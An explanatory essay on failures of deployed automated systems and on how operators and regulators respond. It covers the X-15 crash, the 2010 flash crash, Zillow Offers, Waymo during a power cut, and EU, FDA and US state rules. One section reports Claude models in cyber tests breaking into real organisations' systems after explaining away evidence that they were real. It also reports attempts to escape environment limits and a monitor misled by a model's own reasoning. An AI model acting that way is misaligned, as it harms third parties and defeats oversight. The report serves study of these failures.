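People on the ground had signs of trouble well before the spin. The data from the plane had turned erratic, its reported altitude disagreed with radar, and one controller had noticed that Adams was struggling with the controls. Yet a minute before Adams reported the spin, the flight controller told him that his heading looked "real good". The control room had no display of the direction the nose was pointing. Adams had one, but investigators think he misread it after switching a needle to show roll, and steered as if the needle still showed sideways error.

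The original accident board blamed distraction, the misread display and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on management, which had not required anyone to test the experiment under flight conditions, and on the failure of ground staff and the plane's systems to warn Adams. They think ground control could very likely have saved the plane by calling off the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation by switching off the adaptive controller, as he was supposed to do when he took manual control.

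Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* whether a modern adaptive controller would have coped. They simulated the plane with its original controller, then cut the effectiveness of one tail surface by 80%. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, spun, and developed the oscillation. With their redesigned controller, the simulated plane recovered from the same fault and finished the manoeuvre.

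One of their changes deals with a cause of misleading feedback. If a controller commands 40 degrees of tail movement and the tail can move only 30, the plane will respond less than expected, but that isn't evidence that the plane itself has changed. The redesigned controller calculates how much of the error comes from that limit and adapts only to the rest.

Dydek and colleagues conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with today's methods, but they simulated only one fault, which is not enough to establish that. Their simulation used a simple formula in place of the pilot, so it left out the misread needle and the false instrument readings. Their redesign accounts for a limit on how far the tail can move, while NASA's explanation centres on how fast it could move.

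After the crash, NASA gave its ground controllers a display of the plane's heading, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. The board's flight surgeon recommended testing future pilots for susceptibility to vertigo. The adaptive controller never flew on an X-15 again, because the crash had destroyed the only X-15 that carried it. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was, as of 2014, the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a craft with adaptive flight control.

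### Selling at a pace set by trading volume

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* describes the first official inquiries. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the two US market regulators, spent almost five months reconstructing the events and traced the crash to one investor's decision to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

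The investor used a simple algorithm, not a learning system. Every minute it offered 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It sold an average of 3,750 contracts a minute, which implies that the whole market was trading about 42,000 a minute.

Linking sales to volume makes sense if high volume means that many investors want to buy. But volume also rises when fast traders buy contracts and immediately pass them on to each other. Suppose other trading amounts to 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands five times in the following minute. The algorithm starts by selling 1,800 contracts, 9% of that volume. These add 9,000 to the next minute's volume, so it then sells 2,610, and its pace eventually settles at about 3,270.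 If each contract changed hands 12 times, its pace would keep growing by about 8% or more every minute until it had nothing left to sell, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

The threshold is 1/0.09, or about 11 trades per contract. It works like the retraining threshold in performative prediction, above which each round amplifies the one before. The regulators concluded that high volume in a volatile market does not reliably mean that the market can absorb large sales, according to the reprint in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010).

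The algorithm did not use price, although price would have been a better signal. The regulators reported that the same investor had earlier made a similar sale using a mix of manual trading and algorithms that factored in price and time, and that selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On May 6, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the slide. The regulators later extended trading halts to individual shares.

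This one sale's contribution to the crash is still disputed. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the investor had sold more than half of the contracts while prices were rising again. The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that trading had already become unusually risky for the firms that normally stand ready to buy. In 2015, US authorities accused the London trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. These explanations are compatible, since a sale that a calm market could absorb may do great damage in a fragile one. The feedback mechanism is better supported than the claim that this seller alone set off the crash.

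### Zillow's house purchases

The US property website Zillow used price forecasts to buy homes directly from their owners, renovate them and resell them. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In early November the company announced that it would close the business, Zillow Offers, and cut a quarter of its workforce.

Zillow Group recorded a loss of about $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the next quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. It had stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, so it had presumably already agreed to buy these homes and could not back out when it corrected its forecast.

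When Zillow paused purchases in October, it blamed a backlog of renovations and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later, chief executive Rich Barton said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. The two problems may have made each other worse, because a home that waits longer for a builder sells later, and its price has to be forecast further ahead. If prices wander at random around their trend, doubling the wait from three months to six raises the typical forecast error by about 41%.

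A long wait before resale also delays the evidence that a forecast was wrong. Zillow was buying about 745 homes a week. At that rate, a firm that takes four months to resell a home buys nearly 13,000 more before it learns what the first one was worth. Faster signals exist, such as the sale prices of neighbouring homes, and Zillow must have used some of them, because it wrote down the value of homes it had not yet sold.

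A firm that buys homes to resell can lose money in a rising market if it bases its offers on a bigger rise than occurs. Suppose it expects a $400,000 home to sell for $430,000 in six months and pays $415,000. If the price rises to only $410,000, the firm loses $5,000 before paying for repairs or agents. The closure of Zillow Offers may therefore be less strange than it seemed to The Truth About Mortgage's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down Because It Can't Forecast Future Home Prices*, which argued that anyone who had bought many homes over the previous year should have made a profit.

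Another possible explanation is that owners knew more than the firm about what their homes were worth. Suppose the pricing model cannot distinguish between three homes and values each at $400,000, but they are actually worth $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. The valuations are right on average, but if the firm offers $400,000 for each home, the owner of the best one refuses and the other two accept. The firm then pays $800,000 for homes worth $780,000. Buying faster would make this worse if the firm raised its offers to attract more sellers.

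Zillow's published totals don't show whether its losses came from a bad forecast or from this kind of selection. The company could check by tracking the homes whose owners rejected its offers. If those homes later sold for more than Zillow had offered, while the homes it bought sold for less, owners were using information that the model didn't have. Zillow stopped the losses by closing the business, but other companies that want to buy homes with a pricing model still don't know which problem caused them.

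### Dark traffic lights across San Francisco

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across about a third of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, and the company suspended its service until Sunday evening.

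Waymo's cars correctly treated junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes also asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on a single Saturday, but a sudden spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

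Waymo had introduced these checks when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. They depended on requests arriving at different times. The total work may have been modest. If a tenth of the 7,000 crossings had led to a request, and each request had taken 30 seconds to answer, one person could have answered them all in about six hours. But if half of those requests had come within the same half-hour, Waymo would have needed six people doing nothing else. Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or staff, so outsiders cannot tell how understaffed it was.

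Information about the power cut was available to everyone in the city and would have helped the cars. A single dark traffic light could be an isolated fault, but hundreds at once mean a power cut, and a car with that information has less reason to send a query about each junction. Waymo says it is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. It also plans to improve its emergency procedures and update the training it offers to emergency services.

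This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks when the streets are most unusual. Pedestrians, police officers directing traffic and impatient drivers all make a dark junction harder to judge. Waymo could keep the checks for junctions where its cars' uncertainty is high, and hire or reassign staff for emergencies, but the account does not cover how it will balance a shorter queue against human checks.

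Waymo's first statement did not explain why its cars had stayed still for so long, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted. The company gave its explanation about confirmation requests the following Tuesday. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, block roads and break the phone links between the cars and the staff, so a fix for dark traffic lights would not be enough.

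### Real systems that models took for a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure in which the description given to its AI models was wrong from the start rather than out of date. In tests of their hacking skills, Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

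The models encountered plenty of evidence that these systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that if this were the real internet, its plan would be an actual attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The date was correct, but it may have looked staged because a model's training data end some time before people use it.

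Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was using a complete copy. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but that may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic restarted the run from various points.

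In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed what people told them. In September, after more experiments, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

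The experiments on Mythos 5 support the new explanation. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. Only unmistakable evidence made it stop. When researchers showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model without the task history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. In the workplace benchmark with silent changes, agents mostly kept outdated notes because they had not rechecked them. Mythos 5, by contrast, had seen the evidence and explained it away, so more information of the same kind would probably not have helped.

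A public software repository limited some of the damage by automatically removing a harmful package that Mythos 5 had uploaded, but by then the package had been available for about an hour and 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic learned of three of the incidents only in July, when it searched old test records after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. It found the fourth in records that it identified in August. When Anthropic disclosed the first three, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

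Anthropic has since tightened the isolation of its tests, set stricter requirements for the partners who build them, and added monitoring. One of its existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to also treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. A monitor that relies on an agent's description of its environment can therefore miss cases in which that description is wrong.

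In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after concluding, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. However, in simulated software work unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

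Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious as these four, which involved seven test runs. Seven divided by 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because few of those records came from a model that had been told to attack a target and had an open connection to the internet. The first search, of about 141,000 records, also missed one of the four incidents. Researchers would need to count the runs in which a model met a real system by mistake and left it alone to estimate how often models fail this way, and those runs are much harder to find.

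## What operators do after deployment, and what regulators require

Few operators publish investigations of their own failures, so outsiders learn about everyday practice mostly from surveys and interviews. People who answer a survey may describe what their organisation intends to do, or may not know what it does. Regulators can demand records, but many of the rules that would let them do so for AI are new or do not apply yet.

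### How developers limit their agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main figures cover 86 surveyed systems that were in use or in a pilot. Where developers reported how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes, the number was at most about ten in 68% of systems and fewer than five in 47%.

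Short runs make sense when errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step run about 37%.

The interviewed teams also restricted what their agents could do. One agent investigates software faults but can only read the live system and write a report for an engineer. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance.

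Several teams worried about changes to the model itself. An agent's instructions and tests often fit one model so closely that a newer one breaks them, so one team kept old models running alongside new ones. Teams also avoided fine-tuning (further training on their own data) partly because they would have to repeat it for each new version.

The study's most quoted figure, that 74% of deployed agents rely on people to check their output, is based on 31 answers because every question was optional. Even if those 31 systems were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample was not random, because the researchers advertised the survey at agent-building events, in an online course and on social networks. They also give no response rate.

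Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability through the design of the whole system rather than through better models or algorithms. Their respondents' answers show that teams with working agents limit them tightly, but abandoned projects may have used the same limits. Without records of those projects, nobody can tell how much the limits contributed to reliability. The answers date from 2025, and developers may since have let stronger models run for longer.

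### Whether hospitals check their models

The best survey of monitoring covers American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a questionnaire sent to the head of every US hospital. In 2024, 51% of the general hospitals outside the federal system replied, down from 58% the year before. Of those that gave a usable answer, 71% used predictive AI linked to their patient records. The hospitals that used it reported the following checks:

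| Check | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Estimates of how many hospitals evaluate their predictive models depend on how many models a hospital must check to be counted. The University of Minnesota publicised a study of the 2023 survey which found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. For the same year, Chang and colleagues report 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias if they count hospitals that checked at least a few models, but 63% and 44% if they count only those that checked all or most. A hospital that checks two of its ten models is included only in the higher figures, and the other eight may still put its patients at risk.

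Missing replies could matter as much. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and region between hospitals that replied and those that did not. The weighting cannot correct for hospitals that did not reply because they had no monitoring to report. If only half of the non-responding hospitals that use AI monitor any of it, the true share is about 65% instead of 79%.

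The answers also don't show how often a hospital checks a model, or how bad a result would have to be for the hospital to switch it off. A hospital that looked at a single summary, one month after launch, could truthfully tick the box, but it would have missed a later failure like that of the Boston sepsis model.

Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than those that used a model from their records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals with higher profit margins also tested more. This is worrying because poorer hospitals that buy models trained on other hospitals' patients have a particularly good reason to test them.

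### What engineers describe

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), researchers interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in use, recruited through professional contacts and open calls online. A later paper on the interviews takes its title from one engineer's remark, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). The engineers said they kept models working by retraining often on recent data, keeping older versions as a fallback and adding hand-written rules to catch known errors.

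By the 16th interview, the researchers were hearing the same themes again. That is a reasonable point to stop looking for common practices, but 18 interviews can miss rarer ones. If one engineer in ten uses a method, there is a 15% chance that none of the 18 interviewed uses it.

Published research is also an unreliable guide to practice, because a detection method can be well studied without being widely used. Naveed and Barnett (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and found disconnects between the academic and industry work.

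### From a rule to less harm

A law shows that firms have a duty. Inspections or filings can show whether they follow it, but only comparing outcomes can show whether it reduces harm. Even a widely followed rule may prevent only a small share of failures. Suppose the law requires hospitals to monitor their models and 79% do. If monitoring catches half of all failures and staff act on half of the warnings, the rule prevents about 20% of failures. Full compliance would raise that to only 25%, whereas getting staff to act on every warning would raise it to about 40%, even with compliance still at 79%.

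### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a significant change to a device can require a new application. This works badly for a model that its maker wants to retrain twice a year, so the agency lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the FDA's current guidance on these plans.

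In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of a device describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new marketing application (Ropes & Gray, 2024).

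Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans from two makes of scanner, and its plan lets it retrain the model for a third. The plan specifies which scans to collect and requires each new version to find at least 92% of strokes in a test with 400 stroke patients, without raising more false alarms than before. If the retrained model finds 94% and passes the false-alarm test, the company can release it, update the instructions and file the records. If it finds 91%, the company cannot release it under the plan.

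A new version that also flagged brain tumours would fall outside this plan, however well it performed, because the FDA never reviewed the software for that purpose. The company would have to file a new submission. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding such cases (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The test in a plan needs as much care as the list of changes. A version that actually finds 90% of strokes has about a 10% chance of passing a test that requires 92% on 400 patients. If the company tried ten such versions over five years, each on new patients, the chance that at least one would pass is about 65%. A plan that compared each version only with the previous one would be weaker still. If it allowed each update to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could take the software from 92% to 82%.

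A plan also covers only changes that somebody foresaw. If hospitals adopt an unexpected scan format and the software starts to miss strokes, the repair may fall outside the plan. A rule that delays bad updates will then delay the repair too, and in the meantime hospitals will have to use the faulty version or do without it.

The guidance establishes that this route exists. To find out whether the route protects patients, researchers would have to compare errors or recalls among similar devices with and without plans. Even that comparison could make plans look more effective than they are, because careful companies may be more likely to write one.

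### The EU's rules on monitoring and modification

The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and many medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market.

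Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that the system still complies (*Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

These duties have little practical force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the core rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72 itself, but until the core rules apply, a provider has no high-risk requirements to monitor its systems against.

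The Omnibus also dropped a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first duties begin. The stated aim is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. But regulators will find it harder to compare two hiring systems if one provider reports errors per applicant and the other reports complaints per month.

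The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that this is a change that was not foreseen in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a tool that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether only retraining the system on the last 12 months of applications, or only lowering the score needed for the shortlist, would count as one, though either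 could change who gets a job. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

Several small changes can also add up to a large one that no single assessment covers. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it alerts ward staff. Suppose an update to the first system, fully covered by its plan, lowers a patient's estimated risk from 12% to 8%. If the second system treats anyone below 10% as low-risk, it now waits longer before alerting a nurse, although neither that system nor the patient's condition has changed. The duty to analyse interactions addresses this case, but only if the two companies share data.

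A more basic gap in the definition is that it covers changes to the system but not to its environment. When the Boston hospital changed its diagnosis codes, a model that relied on them became nearly useless, though no one had modified it. Under the Act, only monitoring would detect this kind of failure.

The transitional rules could discourage providers from updating their models. A system already on the market when the core rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private employer could therefore still be using a 2027 hiring model in 2032, even though it had never been assessed and was increasingly out of date, while a provider that redesigned its model to keep it accurate would have to meet every requirement. The exemption spares providers from reassessing products that may work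 well, but one that expired after a few years would keep most of that benefit.

### Reporting incidents

California and New York have laws that require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

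The EU will also require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A provider must report an incident once it has established a likely link to its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). The most serious cases have shorter deadlines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but this duty too depends on the postponed rules about which systems count as high-risk.

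A shorter reporting deadline means other developers are warned sooner, but the explanation is more likely to be wrong. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its models' break-ins about two months later. Neither 72 hours nor 15 days would have been enough time to find the correct one. A sensible rule would require the basic facts quickly and the causes later, and the EU's rules allow an incomplete first report for this reason.

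A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer does not know about the incident. Anthropic found its cases only by searching old test records. California's definition of an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It might not cover a model breaking into a company's computers without hurting anyone.

Even a full set of developers' reports would be hard to interpret, because the number of reports can rise while the number of incidents falls. If developers have 40 incidents in the first year and report 25% of them, then have 30 in the second year and report 80%, the number of reports rises from 10 to 24. Regulators could estimate the share of incidents that developers report by inspecting a random sample of their records, and outside evaluators with enough access could do the same.

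### Evaluators who work inside the laboratories

Outside testers usually get brief access to a finished model. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

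OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such access could reveal problems that tests of a finished model would miss. For example, an evaluator who can read internal records could find out whether a monitor works or whether staff ignored its warnings. This would give outsiders evidence on whether a company follows its own safety rules, which they otherwise have to take on trust.

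Bank examiners are more independent than these evaluators because they work for a public authority and a bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid conflict with the company. The right to publish limits this problem, because a company that ended an agreement after a critical report would attract attention. A law guaranteeing access would offer more protection.

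It is too early to know whether embedded evaluators prevent harm. A record of which problems the company had missed, how serious they were, and how quickly it fixed them would be better evidence than a count of the problems evaluators find. A high count could mean that the company was careless or that the evaluator was thorough.

### Trading halts

Incident reports and evaluations take days or months, which is too slow when automated systems react to one another within seconds. Stock exchanges therefore suspend trading when prices move by a set amount. The pause interrupts the feedback between the systems and gives people time to check for errors and look for buyers, as the five-second pause did in the flash crash of 2010.

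The selling algorithm in that crash sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, so a one-minute halt would have left it with no volume to base its sales on. If other investors had then traded 20,000 contracts in a minute, it would have resumed by selling 1,800 in the next, however fast it had been selling before. The halt resets this feedback loop but does not remove it, so selling can speed up again if fast traders keep trading the contracts among themselves.

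A halt can also attract the selling it is meant to calm, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund needs cash today. It would lose 1% by selling now at a poor price, or 5% if a halt kept it from selling until tomorrow. It should sell now if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 20%. Its sale pushes the price closer to the limit that triggers a halt, which gives the next fund a reason to sell. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues found this effect in a mathematical model, where a halt rule made prices more volatile as they approached the limit.

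China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5% and for the rest of the day after it fell 7%. The market hit both limits on January 4, the rule's first day, and again on January 7, when it fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days.

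The United States had a better experience in March 2020, when falls of 7% triggered 15-minute halts on four days. The market never reached the next limit, at 13%. A working group of exchanges and market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading, and it found no significant magnet effect.

The design of the rules may explain much of the difference. The Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, and reaching the second stopped trading until the next day. If a 15-minute halt would cost the fund 1.5% instead of 5%, the fund should wait unless it thinks a halt is more than 67% likely. The evidence is thin because nobody can observe the same day without the rule. Without the rules, Chinese shares might have fallen just as far, and American shares might also have steadied.

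Trading halts can also disrupt related markets. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual stocks and funds 1,278 times. A fund that holds 500 stocks is hard to price when many of them are not trading, and some funds briefly sold for much less than their holdings were worth. Designers of similar pauses for AI agents should check which other systems depend on the agents being paused.

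### Rules that come up for review on a schedule

Like models, rules go out of date. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years a developer could match a model at that threshold using about 10²⁵ operations, and the new model would fall outside the definition. To keep up with such changes, the law requires a state department to review its definitions every year and recommend updates.

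The case for reviewing rules on a fixed schedule resembles the case for scheduled retraining. A legislature that waits for a trigger usually acts only after a disaster or a scandal, and by then the rule may have been wrong for years. With a review every two years, a rule that becomes outdated is reviewed a year later on average, and passing the change takes more time. For example, the Digital Omnibus became law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025.

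The most obvious objection to revising rules is the cost to companies. They must read the new rules, repeat tests and rewrite documents, and small firms have the fewest people to do this. But a review may lead to no change, or to one with limited effects. Schnurr notes that under the EU's general product rules, a company that modifies a product does not have to repeat tests on the parts the modification doesn't affect. Legislators could apply the same principle when they modify a rule.

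Companies may also hesitate to invest if the rules could change. The EU's recent experience supports this objection. The Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk duties, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. Politicians had agreed on the delay in May, but companies that prepared early had already spent the money. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, due in February, appeared only on May 19.

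That revision responded to missed deadlines, though, and a review on a known date would be easier to plan for. It would also fit Lucas's case for stable, well-understood rules. But a known date also lets companies rush products out beforehand if the new rule exempts those already on sale.

The objection about regulatory capture is harder to answer. Each review gives companies another chance to weaken a rule, and they can afford to send experts to every meeting, while job applicants rejected by a hiring model cannot. The Omnibus cites consultations with "stakeholders" and a compliance burden that was heavier than expected. Schnurr's paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though its publisher says the companies are not responsible for its contents. This doesn't prove capture, since the companies may be right about the burden, and the same law that delayed the high-risk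 duties also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

Capture can also occur when a rule is left alone, since an outdated rule may suit companies that have already adapted to it. The default after a deadlocked review matters because opponents can get their way by delaying if the rule then lapses, and those who benefit from an outdated rule can do the same if it stays in force. It is safer for duties such as monitoring or incident reporting to continue by default, because ending them would also remove the evidence needed to judge them. Numerical thresholds and technical definitions are better suited to frequent change, provided the regulator publishes its reasons and supporting data.
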